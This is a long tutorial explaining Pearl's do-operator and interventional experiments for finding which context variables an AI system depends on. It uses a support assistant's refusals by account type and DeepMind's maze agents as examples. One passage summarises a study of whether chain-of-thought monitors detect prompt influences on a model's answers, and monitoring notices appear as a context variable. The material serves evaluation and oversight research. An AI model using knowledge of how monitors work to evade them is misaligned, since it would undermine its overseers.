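# Using Pearl's do-operator to test which context variables an AI system depends on

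## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on its context?

The do-operator is notation from causal inference, the study of what happens when someone changes part of a system. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced it in the 1990s to distinguish what tends to accompany a certain value of a variable from what would happen if someone set the variable to that value. The distinction also applies to AI systems. The answers of a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, vary with the person asking, the wording of the request and the rest of the conversation. Some of these features are associated with different answers only because they tend to occur with the feature that causes the difference.

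Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software runs a support assistant built on a language model. The company's software puts the customer's account type, free or paid, at the start of every message the model receives. After a month, an engineer finds in the logs that the assistant refused paying customers more often than free ones. She suspects that the model responds to the account type. But most paying customers are firms with employees, and these firms ask about payroll access and colleagues' passwords, which the assistant may well refuse to discuss with anyone. Those questions could explain the difference even if the account type has no effect, so the refusal counts alone can't confirm her suspicion.

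The engineer could make three different claims about account type and refusals. The first is that refusals vary with account type, which she has already shown by counting. The second is that account type predicts refusals, meaning that a rule fitted to this month's logs would forecast next month's refusals better if it included account type than if it didn't. This claim is slightly stronger, because a small difference may be useless for forecasting and because the forecast holds only while the mix of customers stays roughly the same. The third is that changing the account type would change the refusals, so that if the software wrote "free" where it now writes "paid", and the same customers sent the same messages, the assistant would refuse less. Only the third claim is about what the assistant depends on, and the engineer cannot establish it from her counts without assuming something about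 how the patterns in the logs arose.

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines the difference between associational and causal concepts. An associational concept, such as correlation or regression, is any relationship that can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. A causal concept cannot be defined from that distribution alone, because the distribution contains no information about how it would change if outside conditions changed. Pearl observes that probability theory can express that symptoms and diseases occur together but has no notation for stating that symptoms do not cause diseases.

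### Variables, graphs and equations

A context variable is a feature of an AI system's input or surroundings that can take different values. Examples are the account type, the kind of request, and whether there is a notice that someone is monitoring the session.

A language model usually draws each word at random from probabilities it has computed, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and help on the next. The context therefore influences a probability distribution over outputs, and a single answer is one draw from that distribution. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) describes a language model with frozen weights (the numbers adjusted in training) as assigning each prompt one probability distribution over output texts. The paper adds that causal questions are often about properties of the text, such as topic or style, and less about individual words. Refusal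 is one such property. Many different texts count as refusals, and the probability of a refusal is the sum of their probabilities.

The system state is everything inside the system that can affect its next output: the weights, any memory, the conversation so far and the random numbers used in sampling. In principle, the context and state together determine the output. We assign probabilities to outputs because nobody ordinarily knows or controls the random numbers.

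A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For the assistant, let W be whether the customer is a firm with employees, X the account type, Z the kind of request, S the system state and Y whether the assistant refuses. An arrow runs from W to X, since firms with employees need the paid version, and another from W to Z, since such firms ask about payroll and passwords. Z and S each have an arrow to Y. The arrow in dispute runs from X to Y. Pearl stresses that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown strength, while a missing arrow rules one out. Omitting an arrow from Z to X, for instance, assumes that what a customer asks today doesn't affect the type of account she already has.

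A structural causal model turns the graph into a set of equations, one for each variable, that computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise:

- W = f_W(U_W)
- X = f_X(W, U_X)
- Z = f_Z(W, U_Z)
- Y = f_Y(X, Z, S)

Each U stands for causes that the diagram leaves out, such as a discount that led a sole trader to buy the paid version. The functions can have any form. If every conversation consists of one message and the assistant keeps no memory, S consists only of the weights and the random numbers, and the random numbers serve the same purpose as the U terms elsewhere. The question about the disputed arrow is now whether the value of f_Y ever changes when X changes and Z and S do not.

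These structural equations only assign a value to the variable on the left, so they can't be reversed. We can use algebra to rearrange y = βx + u into x = (y − u)/β, but if x is a disease and y its symptom, the second version suggests that the symptom causes the disease. The equations must also be autonomous, meaning that we can replace one while the others still hold. If the company's software began to write "free" on every message, that rule would replace the equation for X, but customers would send the same requests as before and the model would process them in the same way.

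In this graph W is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. W affects the account type directly and the refusal through the request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the textbook example. Atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather, so the needle predicts storms, but moving it by hand doesn't change the weather. Likewise, the engineer's logs could look the same even if f_Y ignored the account type.

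In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) deliberately created an ambiguity of this kind, using small agents that had learned by trial and error to move around a grid. Each agent had to collect a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor. One agent had trained only on mazes where each floor type always went with the same side, and the other had trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In mazes with the fixed pairing, the two behaved almost identically, and both went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then varied the pill's position independently of the floor. The agent with the varied training still went to a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but for the other agent the probability fell to 0.536, close to chance. When they varied the floor instead,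 the agent trained on the fixed pairing followed it about 99% of the time, while the floor made almost no difference to the agent with the varied training. The agent trained on the fixed pairing had been relying on the floor all along, but this could not be seen from its record of successes.

### A definition of dependence

The maze suggests what to ask of the assistant. Its output shows interventional dependence on X if there are two values x and x′ of X, and a setting z of the other context variables, for which

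P(y | do(x), do(z)) ≠ P(y | do(x′), do(z))

for at least one outcome y.

Capital letters name variables and small letters their values. Here y is a refusal, x is "paid" and x′ is "free". The expression do(x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, regardless of the value its usual causes would have given it, and do(z) means the same for all the other context variables. The vertical bar reads "given". The left side is the probability of a refusal when the engineer writes "paid" above a particular payroll request, and the right side is the probability when she writes "free" above the same request. Because z is the same on both sides, any difference between them can only come from the account type. The probability is taken over the random numbers in the system state, with the weights held fixed. W is left out because, if the graph is right, information about the customer reaches the model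 only through the account type and the request, and the engineer has set both.

The definition takes the condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses to say what an arrow means and applies it to probabilities. The entry's example is a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, which is 1 if somebody presses it and 0 if not. With the igniter at 0, changing the gas level does nothing to the flame. The flame still depends on the gas level, because changing the gas level changes the flame when the igniter is at 1. Similarly, if the assistant ignored account type for password questions but responded to it for refund questions, it would still depend on account type.

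One well-measured difference at one setting is enough to establish dependence. Even after many settings show no difference, an untested one still might, so in practice a claim of independence covers only the settings that were tested. The definition also sets no minimum size for the difference. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point in the refusal rate counts, as does a large shift at a setting that no customer will ever produce, so a finding of dependence is not by itself a reason to worry.

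Whether an AI system depends on a variable can change with the other variables the engineer lists. For example, account type might affect the reply only by determining which page of instructions the company's software places before the customer's message. If the engineer lists that page as a context variable, she holds it fixed, so changing the account type has no effect. If she leaves it off the list, the page changes with the account type and the dependence appears. Both results are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about direct causes, which can stop being direct once the model includes a variable that lies in between. The choice of outcome also matters, since the length or warmth of a reply may depend on account type even though refusal does not. Each result applies only to one checkpoint, a saved version of the system's weights. Further training can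 change f_Y, so the engineer has to repeat the test afterward.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactuals, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches with seeing, doing and imagining. A question of association is how often the assistant refuses customers who happen to have paid accounts, written P(y | x), which can be answered from the logs. A question of intervention is how often it would refuse if the company's software marked every customer as paying, written P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual question is whether a particular customer with a paid account, who was refused on Tuesday, would have got help if her account had been free. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions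 are typically about the future and counterfactual ones about the past. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. The month of logs therefore does not determine what relabelling customers would do, and even a flawless relabelling experiment would not in general determine whether Tuesday's customer would have got help with a free account.

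### Where the method came from

The graphs are the oldest part, dating from 1921, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright published path diagrams that joined linear equations to arrows showing the direction of influence. In the same era, the British statistician Ronald Fisher made randomisation the basis of experimental design, letting chance decide who receives a treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that, in the terms used above, this replaces the function that normally determines the treatment with a source of randomness unrelated to anything else in the system.

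In 1943, the economist Trygve Haavelmo represented interventions by modifying the equations of a model. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold made this step explicit in 1960 and called it "wiping out". Pearl has credited a slide that the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed at a 1991 congress in Uppsala, which illustrated how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates one of its variables. Pearl combined that picture with structural equations and published the result in *Biometrika* in 1995 and in a book in 2000. Another tradition, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974, starts from the outcomes each individual would have under each treatment. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe this approach, structural equations and graphs as three frameworks for the same subject.

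### Why AI systems suit it

Most of the people and economies that these researchers built their tools to study are hard to experiment on. A doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot go back and see what would have happened without it. An experimenter can often return an AI system to an earlier state and try something different. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues used could reset an agent to its initial state, run its history forwards or backwards, change the random seed, or start a new branch from any point. To make this possible, they rewrote the agent and its environment as deterministic functions of the previous state and a random seed, that is, as a structural causal model. Their agents were tiny, but they argue that the methods carry over in principle to more complex cases.

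The engineer can likewise take one stored message, send it to fresh copies of the assistant a few hundred times with "paid" at its head and a few hundred times with "free", and compare the refusal rates. She does not have to find two customers who are alike in everything except account type. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, notes that people who evaluate language models already work by manipulating inputs.

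An intervention that is easy to make can still change more than the variable being tested. A variable in a prompt is expressed in words, so changing the variable also changes the wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) centres its analysis on this problem. Testing on a copy of the system can introduce other changes. If the working assistant consults a customer's past conversations and the engineer's copy starts with an empty memory, she has changed the system state, and her result describes the copy rather than the working assistant.

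## How does setting a variable differ from observing it?

When the engineer finds a paid account in her logs, the account type is also a clue to what kind of customer she is looking at, but it gives her no such clue if she sets it herself. The do-operator expresses this difference as a calculation on the structural causal model. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(x) as deleting the function that determines X, replacing it with the constant x, and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model.

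### Replacing one equation

To find P(refusal | do(free)) for the support assistant, the engineer would take four steps:

1. Delete the equation for the account type, X = f_X(W, U_X).
2. Write X = free in its place.
3. Leave the equations for W, Z and Y alone, along with the probabilities of the U terms and of the system state S.
4. Recompute every variable in the order of the arrows, and work out how often Y is a refusal.

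The altered model is:

- W = f_W(U_W)
- X = free
- Z = f_Z(W, U_Z)
- Y = f_Y(X, Z, S)

For example, the manager of a building firm with a paid account asks how to reset a colleague's payroll password. In the altered model, the account type is "free", but the firm still has employees and the manager still sends the same request. Whether the assistant's reply changes depends on f_Y.

Step 3 keeps the other equations fixed, but the values they produce may change. For example, if the account type determines which page of instructions the software adds, the relabelled firm gets a different page in step 4. Setting X can change anything that X influences, directly or through other variables, but not X's own causes. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) illustrates this on a graph, where the operation removes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

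The new equation can also set X at random. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) allows an intervention to give X any probability distribution, so the engineer could toss a coin to decide whether each message carries "paid" or "free". Setting X to a constant is the special case in which one value has probability 1.

### The factor that disappears

The same operation has a simple form in terms of probabilities. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the graph allows us to write the probability of any combination of values as a product with one factor for each variable. Each factor is the probability of that variable's value given its direct causes:

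P(w, x, z, y) = P(w) P(x | w) P(z | w) P(y | x, z)

The factor P(x | w) describes how different kinds of customer come to have their account types. An intervention replaces the equation behind this factor, so the factor drops out:

P(w, z, y | do(x)) = P(w) P(z | w) P(y | x, z)

Pearl calls this formula the truncated factorisation. *Causal Structure Learning* lists two other names for it, the g-formula (Robins, 1986) and the manipulated density (Spirtes and colleagues, 2000).

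Conditioning on x keeps all four factors and divides by the overall probability of x:

P(w, z, y | x) = P(w) P(x | w) P(z | w) P(y | x, z) / P(x)

By Bayes' rule, P(w) P(x | w) / P(x) equals P(w | x), so the two results differ only in the weight given to each kind of customer w. The weight is P(w), that kind's share of all customers, after an intervention, and P(w | x), its share of the customers who have account type x, after an observation. *Closed-Form Results for Prior Constraints in Sum-Product Networks* writes the intervention as a division too. It divides the joint probability by P(x | w), the probability of x given its direct causes, whereas conditioning divides it by P(x).

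An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the customers are firms with employees, and 80% of those firms and 20% of the other customers have paid accounts. Firms ask about payroll or passwords in 60% of their messages, and other customers do so in 10%. The assistant ignores the account type and refuses half of these sensitive requests and nothing else. It therefore refuses 30% of messages from firms and 5% of messages from other customers.

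| | Share of firms among the customers counted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observe "paid" | 80% | 25% |
| Observe "free" | 20% | 10% |
| Set "paid" for everyone | 50% | 17.5% |
| Set "free" for everyone | 50% | 17.5% |

In the logs, paying customers get two and a half times as many refusals as free customers, but changing their label would have no effect on refusals. To condition on "paid", the engineer looks only at the paying customers, most of whom are firms. To compute the effect of setting "paid", she keeps every customer and changes the label of the half who are free.

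*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of the most extreme case of this difference. A common cause U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy U, so X has no effect on Y. Observing X = 1 implies that U = 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1. Setting X to 1 doesn't change U, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is p. If p is 0.01, observing X = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.01 to 1, while setting X to 1 leaves it at 0.01.

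### The maze with grass and sand

The maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind comes close to this extreme. It is an early demonstration on small agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Agent A trained only on matched mazes, where each floor type always goes with the same pill side, and agent B trained on all four combinations. In the causal graph, a hidden variable determines both R, the side of the pill, and F, the floor type. Arrows from R and F lead to T, the end of the maze that the agent chooses.

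For each run, the researchers picked one of the two matched mazes at random, then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other side, and let the agent walk to one end. They estimated every probability from 1,000 such runs, or rollouts. The observational and interventional probabilities of going left are:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left)

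P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

The symbol Σ_f means a sum over the two floor types. As with the customers, only the last term differs.

An ideal agent that looks only at the floor would always go left on the floor type that came with a left-hand pill in training, and right on the other. In a matched maze, a left-hand pill always comes with the first floor type, so the agent goes left with probability 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If a researcher puts the pill on the left regardless of the floor, each floor type has probability ½, so the agent goes left with probability 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 0.5. An ideal agent that looks only at the pill would go left with probability 1 in both cases.

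| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P(left \| pill left) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| P(left \| do(pill left)) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| P(right \| do(pill right)) | 0.473 | 0.996 |

The pill's position barely affected where agent A went. With the pill set to the right, agent A went right with probability 0.473 (last row). Every run ends on the left or the right, so it went left with probability 1 − 0.473 = 0.527. Moving the pill to the left raised that probability by less than one percentage point, to 0.536, so the 0.536 does not mean that agent A followed the pill about half of the time. For agent B, the same change raised the probability of going left from 0.004 to 0.996. Agent B's values were also near 0.5 when the researchers set the floor (0.515 and 0.497), because it ignored the floor and the pill was on each side about half of the time.

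The gap between 0.536 and the ideal 0.5 probably has little to do with the pill. Both of agent A's figures would be roughly the same if, by chance, about 53% of the sampled floors were the type on which it goes left. Déletang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that their estimates need them. Their method also keeps every estimate below 1 because it starts from a flat prior, which is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the count. An agent that succeeded in all 250 of 250 runs would score 251/252, or 0.996, so agent B may never have missed the pill.

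According to the paper's text, agent A trained on mazes that paired sand with a left-hand pill and grass with a right-hand one, but in the results table it goes left on grass and right on sand. The labels seem to have been swapped in one of the two places, and a similar swap occurs in the paper's next experiment. The conclusion is the same under either labelling, because agent A follows the floor and ignores the pill.

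The researchers could not have calculated the interventional figures from records of matched mazes alone. The formula for do(R = left) requires data on what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the type paired with the right. The fixed pairing never produces such a maze, so the researchers had to create one.

### Hidden effects and hidden directions

Correlation can also hide an effect. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues tested agents in a room with a key and a reward behind a door. The door was sometimes closed, and the agent then needed the key to open it. One agent almost always took the key when the door was closed, and about half the time when it was open. It collected the reward in at least 97% of runs whether or not it had taken the key, so the key looked irrelevant. But when the researchers set whether it had the key, its success rate was 98% with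 the key and 50% without. The agent had skipped the key almost only when the door was open, whereas the researchers also withheld it when the door was closed, and in those runs the agent failed.

Observation alone may not show which of two variables influences the other. Déletang and colleagues put a red and a blue agent in a corridor, where both stepped left or right at the same time. One was a leader that chose at random, and the other copied the leader but made a random move 10% of the time. The record of their steps fits "blue leads" and "red leads" equally well, because we can write the same joint distribution as P(blue) P(red | blue) or as P(red) P(blue | red). Observation therefore left the probability that blue was the leader at 0.5. The researchers then forced red to step left. If red leads, this removes P(red) and leaves P(blue | red), so blue should usually follow to the left.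 If blue leads, it removes P(red | blue) and leaves P(blue), so blue should go either way equally often. When blue stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823, and when blue stepped left, it fell to 0.361. We can roughly check the first figure by assuming that an imitator goes the wrong way about one time in ten, which gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

### When observing is enough

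Setting X and observing it give the same distribution over the other variables whenever X has no causes in the model. An intervention then removes the factor P(x), and conditioning divides by P(x), so both leave the same product. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) derives this as a corollary of the truncated factorisation. This result is also why experimenters randomise X.

Even if X has causes, observing X and setting X can give the same probability for some outcomes and different probabilities for others. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of an office fire alarm. A fire, which has a probability of 0.005, heats the building and sets off the alarm 98% of the time. The alarm also sounds 15% of the time when there is no fire, and it causes people to evacuate. Someone who hears the alarm should raise the probability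 of a fire to 0.032 and the probability that the building is hot from 0.055 to 0.08. Someone who knows that a malfunction triggered it should leave both probabilities unchanged. The probability of an evacuation is 0.98 in both cases, because the alarm affects evacuation and no common cause connects them by another route.

Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for converting between observational and interventional probabilities, includes a general test for whether observing X can stand in for setting it. The test is to delete the arrows that leave X and check whether X and Y could still be associated through the remaining arrows. If they couldn't, observing X can stand in for setting it. The alarm and the evacuation pass the test, because nothing connects them once the arrow from the alarm to the evacuation is deleted. The alarm and the fire fail, because the arrow between them runs into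 the alarm and so remains. The engineer's raw counts also fail, because deleting the disputed arrow from account type to refusal leaves a path that runs back from account type to W, then forward through the request to the refusal.

Her counts would show the effect of setting the account type if she compared only customers who sent the same kind of request. With Z held at one value, W can no longer affect the refusal through Z, and P(y | x, z) equals P(y | do(x), z). But the equality depends on the graph being right. If firms also write more curtly and the assistant responds to tone, a second path runs from W to the refusal, and comparing customers with the same kind of request doesn't block it. If she sets the account type and writes the full message herself, she doesn't need to assume she has found every such path.

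### Is intervening a kind of conditioning?

Some philosophers doubt that interventions need their own kind of probability. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Franz Huber (2024) argues that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities, as long as we condition on everything we have learned. When we observe X = x, we learn that it is true, but when we intervene, we also learn that it was made true. If we then condition only on X = x being true, we leave out part of the evidence.

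The missing part concerns the background variables, which are the U terms and random numbers that no equation in the model determines. An intervention gives no information about them, so they keep the probabilities they had before. Huber therefore conditions on x together with a complete list u of background values, and averages over the possible lists:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

Ordinary conditioning has the same form, with P(u | x) as the last term. In the model, u and x together determine y, so each P(y | x, u) is 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty comes from the weights on u. Huber shows that conditioning on X's direct causes is also enough to calculate the effect of setting X. W is the only direct cause of the account type in the graph, and the figures invented above give 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175, the rate in the table.

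Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, an undated earlier version, instead conditions on the single statement that events obey the altered equations. It also connects the do-operator to imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1976. Conditioning rules out every possibility in which X is not x and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each such possibility to the one that would have come about if X had been x. The engineer did this with the free customers by keeping them and changing their label.

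Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it indicates, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would bring about. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek traced much of the dispute between the two groups to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a special case of evidential decision theory, in which the evidence includes that the decision maker brought about the act herself.

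We can apply this idea to the assistant by adding a variable I that records who determined the account type. Its values are "nobody intervened", "the engineer wrote paid" and "the engineer wrote free". P(y | do(paid)) is then the ordinary conditional probability of a refusal given that the engineer wrote "paid", so Huber's thesis holds mathematically.

The engineer still needs an experiment, though. Nobody intervened in any of the logged cases, so her logs contain no instance of the event she would have to condition on. The formula with background variables doesn't help her either, because she cannot observe the random numbers or all the reasons a customer chose one account over the other. Huber stresses that this formula requires no causal graph, only a division of the variables into background and the rest, and infers that causal inference is possible without assuming a causal model. But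 if a customer's background values led her to choose a free account, "paid" never occurs with those values, so the observed frequencies leave P(y | x, u) undefined. Huber acknowledges the problem of conditions with probability zero and replies that one can always consult the causal model, but doing so brings back the causal assumptions.

The maze has the same gap. A hidden variable determines both the side of the pill and the floor, so the pill is never on the left when that variable has the value that puts it on the right. Huber's formula requires the agent's behaviour in that case, which Déletang and colleagues could obtain only by moving the pill. Huber keeps the distinction between what is true and what someone has made true. In his earlier version, he proves that this distinction disappears only for a person who makes no causal assumptions.

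## When is a variable set independently of the system's state?

An experimenter can set a variable by hand and still learn nothing about its effect. Suppose she checks the atmospheric pressure and then moves the barometer needle to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the needle would still predict storms, even though she chose its position freely, because the pressure influenced her choice. The support engineer would make the same mistake if she read each message and wrote "paid" above the ones that seemed to come from a business. Her figures would mix the effect of the label with the effect of the requests, as the logs did. She needs to know which ways of choosing the account type give her P(y | do(x)).

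### Two conditions and a proof

For this purpose it helps to separate the random numbers from the rest of the system state. Write the output as

Y = f(X, S, E)

where X is the context variable, E is the random numbers, or sampling noise, and S is everything else in the system state. The rest of the prompt stays the same from run to run. If it varied, we would have to treat it like S.

Let D be the device that chooses X. It could be a coin, a script or the engineer herself, as long as nothing else influences the value of X. The device sets X independently of the system's state if:

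1. D is statistically independent of S and E taken together.
2. D affects Y only through X, so it does not change S, E or the function f.

Under these conditions, P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)) for every value x that the device sometimes chooses. Setting X to x leaves S and E as they were, so

P(y | do(x)) = P(f(x, S, E) = y).

In the runs where the device chose x,

P(y | x) = P(f(X, S, E) = y | X = x) = P(f(x, S, E) = y | X = x) = P(f(x, S, E) = y).

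The first step relies on condition 2, because the same f has to apply whichever value the device picks. The second step puts x in place of X. The third step uses condition 1. Because X depends only on D, learning that X = x gives no information about S and E, so we can drop the conditioning on X = x.

D must be independent of S and E jointly, not just of each one separately. Suppose S and E are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and someone sets X to 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither S nor E alone gives any information about X. But if the output Y doesn't depend on X and is also 1 exactly when S and E differ, then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is ½. An experimenter who sorts runs into groups after reading the answers creates this kind of dependence, because each answer depends on S and E together.

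### Pearl, Woodward and Dawid

Pearl's replaced equation defines the quantity the engineer wants to estimate but places no requirements on the device she uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls replacing the equation a setting intervention and raises a worry about circularity. Pearl requires an intervention to leave every other mechanism intact, including any that leads from X to Y, so someone who wants to find out whether X affects Y would seem to need to know about that mechanism already. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* raises a similar objection, arguing that the concept of an intervention needs a definition because whether a decision counts as one depends on the causal relationships in the domain.

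The philosopher James Woodward offered one in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). He describes an intervention as a variable I with its own place among the causes, and always defines it relative to a particular outcome Y. In the encyclopedia's version, I must meet four conditions:

- I is the only cause of X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
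- No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The experimenter who checked the atmospheric pressure violates the third condition. A placebo effect violates the second, since patients may recover because they took a pill, even if the drug in it does nothing. The engineer would have the same problem if her script sent the "paid" messages to a server with a newer version of the assistant. None of the four conditions refers to whether X affects Y, so she can check them before she knows whether it does. Woodward's account adds this to Pearl's.

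Woodward also defines the effect of X on Y as the difference in Y between two set values of X. If Y = aX + U, then setting X to x gives ax + U, which includes U, the contribution of everything else. The difference in Y between setting X to x and setting it to x′ is a(x − x′), which comes from X alone.

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2020) introduces a regime indicator F. Like the variable I in the discussion of Huber's thesis, F records who determined the account type, and its value is "idle" when nobody intervened. Unlike I, it has no probabilities of its own, because it stands for a decision. Observing the account type X can replace setting it if the reply Y is independent of F given X, meaning that once we know the account type, knowing whether somebody imposed it doesn't change our forecast of the reply.

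To show when this holds, Dawid separates the value that the usual process selects, X*, from the value that actually applies. He calls the selection ignorable if the distribution of Y does not depend on X* when someone imposes either value. His proof that ignorability is sufficient parallels the one above. Customers who get "paid" through the usual process respond like customers with X* = paid who have "paid" imposed on them. By ignorability, those customers respond like any others who have "paid" imposed on them, whatever their X*.

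Dawid points out that observational data cannot test ignorability, because X and X* always agree in such data. With an AI system, the engineer can create cases where they differ by taking stored messages from paying customers, changing the label to "free" and running them again. With the invented figures from earlier, the assistant would refuse 25% of these messages, compared with 10% of the messages from customers who really have free accounts. Both groups carry the label "free", so the gap shows that the company's usual way of assigning labels is not ignorable.

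### Random choice and resets

According to Dawid, the most convincing reason to assume ignorability is knowing that a randomising device made the selection. If the engineer tosses a coin for each message, the result is unrelated to the assistant's memory or random numbers, so she doesn't have to know what the memory contains or keep it constant. But the coin secures only the first condition. If the "paid" messages go to a different server, choosing them by coin toss doesn't remove that difference.

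She can also meet the first condition by resetting the system, so that every run starts from the same distribution of states. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study chains of thought, the reasoning text that language models write before their answers. It tests whether a monitor that reads this text can tell that an addition to the prompt influenced the answer. The same model runs on the same problem with and without the addition, and each run starts from a fresh execution state, so the randomness has the same distribution in both groups.

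Their appendix puts the two groups into one probability model by means of an auxiliary assignment. X takes the value x with probability ρ_x, independently of all the noise in the model, its environment, the procedure that labels the outcome and the monitor. The noise sources may depend on one another. For the outcome alone, the pooled distribution is

P(x, y) = ρ_x P(y | do(x)).

Dividing by ρ_x gives P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)). This assignment is only a way to write down the probabilities, and Fu and colleagues stress that nobody has to randomise the number of runs in each group. The engineer could run "paid" 300 times and then "free" 100 times, as long as each run starts afresh.

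A reset does not have to restore exactly the same state each time. Fu and colleagues warn that setting the same random seed for two runs does not prove that they shared the same state. For example, an extra word in the prompt could change which random number the model uses for each word of the answer. Such a mismatch does no harm when the engineer compares refusal rates, but it matters if she wants to know what a particular answer would have been.

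Resets protect only against changes that the experimenter can undo. If the company that hosts the model replaces it between the 300 "paid" runs and the 100 "free" runs, fresh sessions won't make the two groups comparable, but a random order would have spread both groups across the old and new models. If the order is random but the sessions aren't reset, the result describes an assistant whose memory already contains a mixture of "paid" and "free" messages. Using both methods avoids these problems.

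### How independence fails

An earlier run can affect a later one through what the system stores or what it changes in its environment. Suppose the engineer sends all the "paid" messages first and the assistant keeps its memory between runs. By the time she sends the first "free" message, the memory holds hundreds of conversations, so S differs between the groups. Dawid's version of the requirement is that the distribution of each unit's response depends only on that unit's treatment. He notes that this rules out cases like vaccination, where one person's protection depends partly on who else is vaccinated. The engineer can meet the requirement by restoring the same saved memory before every run. That memory should be copied from the working assistant, not empty.

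A model can also change while the engineer collects data, because its developer trains it further or replaces it with a new version under the same name. It is best to test one saved checkpoint throughout. If the provider doesn't offer that, she can divide the test into short blocks, send both labels in random order within each block, and compare them only within blocks. An update then affects both labels equally in almost every block. She should also record any version number the provider reports, so that she can leave out a block that an update interrupted.

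Experimenters can make a variable depend on the system's state by choosing the next prompt based on the last answer. Suppose the assistant ignores account type but, because of differences in its memory, refuses 40% of requests in half of the sessions and 10% in the other half. The engineer sends two requests per session. If the assistant refuses the first, she writes "free" on the second to see whether that helps, and otherwise she writes "paid". After a refusal, the chance that she is in a high-refusal session is 80%, and after a helpful answer it is 40%. On the second request she therefore sees a refusal rate of 34% for "free" and 22% for "paid", although setting either label regardless of the first answer would give 25%.

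To avoid this, she can write down the whole schedule of prompts before the first run. If she has good reasons to adapt as she goes, she can toss a coin after each answer to choose the next label, and then compare sessions with the same history. The coin can be biased, and its odds can depend on the earlier answers. Dawid similarly assumes, for treatments given in succession, that the choice of the second is ignorable given everything before it. Both labels must remain possible after every history. Under the engineer's original rule, "paid" never follows a refusal, so her records contain no information about that case.

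Discarding runs after an experiment can destroy independence. Suppose the assistant refuses 20 of 100 requests under each label, "paid" and "free", but gives longer answers to paying customers. Thirty of the 80 helpful "paid" answers exceed a length limit, and the engineer discards them as invalid. The refusal rate for "paid" rises to 20 of 70, or 29%, while the rate for "free" stays at 20%. Fu and colleagues note that applying the same exclusion rule to both groups does not by itself prevent this, because the retained runs can only be used to estimate the outcome rate among runs that produced a valid label. Woodward's four conditions, as the encyclopedia gives them, still hold. The coin had no improper causes or effects, but the selection made it dependent on S and E among the remaining runs.

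The engineer should therefore count every run she started and treat cut-off answers as a separate outcome. If she can't tell whether those answers would have been refusals, she can report a range for the "paid" group's refusal rate, from 20% if none of the thirty would have been to 50% if all of them would have. Fu and colleagues also mention the option of including the selection procedure in what the experiment evaluates. That would make sense if the company's software also rejected overlong answers and tried again. The results would then describe the assistant together with that procedure.

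In long tasks, the system may have written part of the context itself. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on each customer, and the engineer wants to know whether the note "runs a business" leads to refusals. The assistant wrote that note because of earlier messages, and those messages may also affect its later answers directly. Comparing customers with and without the note therefore doesn't separate the note's effect from the effect of the messages. The engineer can instead pause the conversation, toss a coin to decide whether the note is present, and let the assistant continue. Or she can load the same saved conversation into fresh copies, half with the note and half without.

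### The maze where position stores the cue

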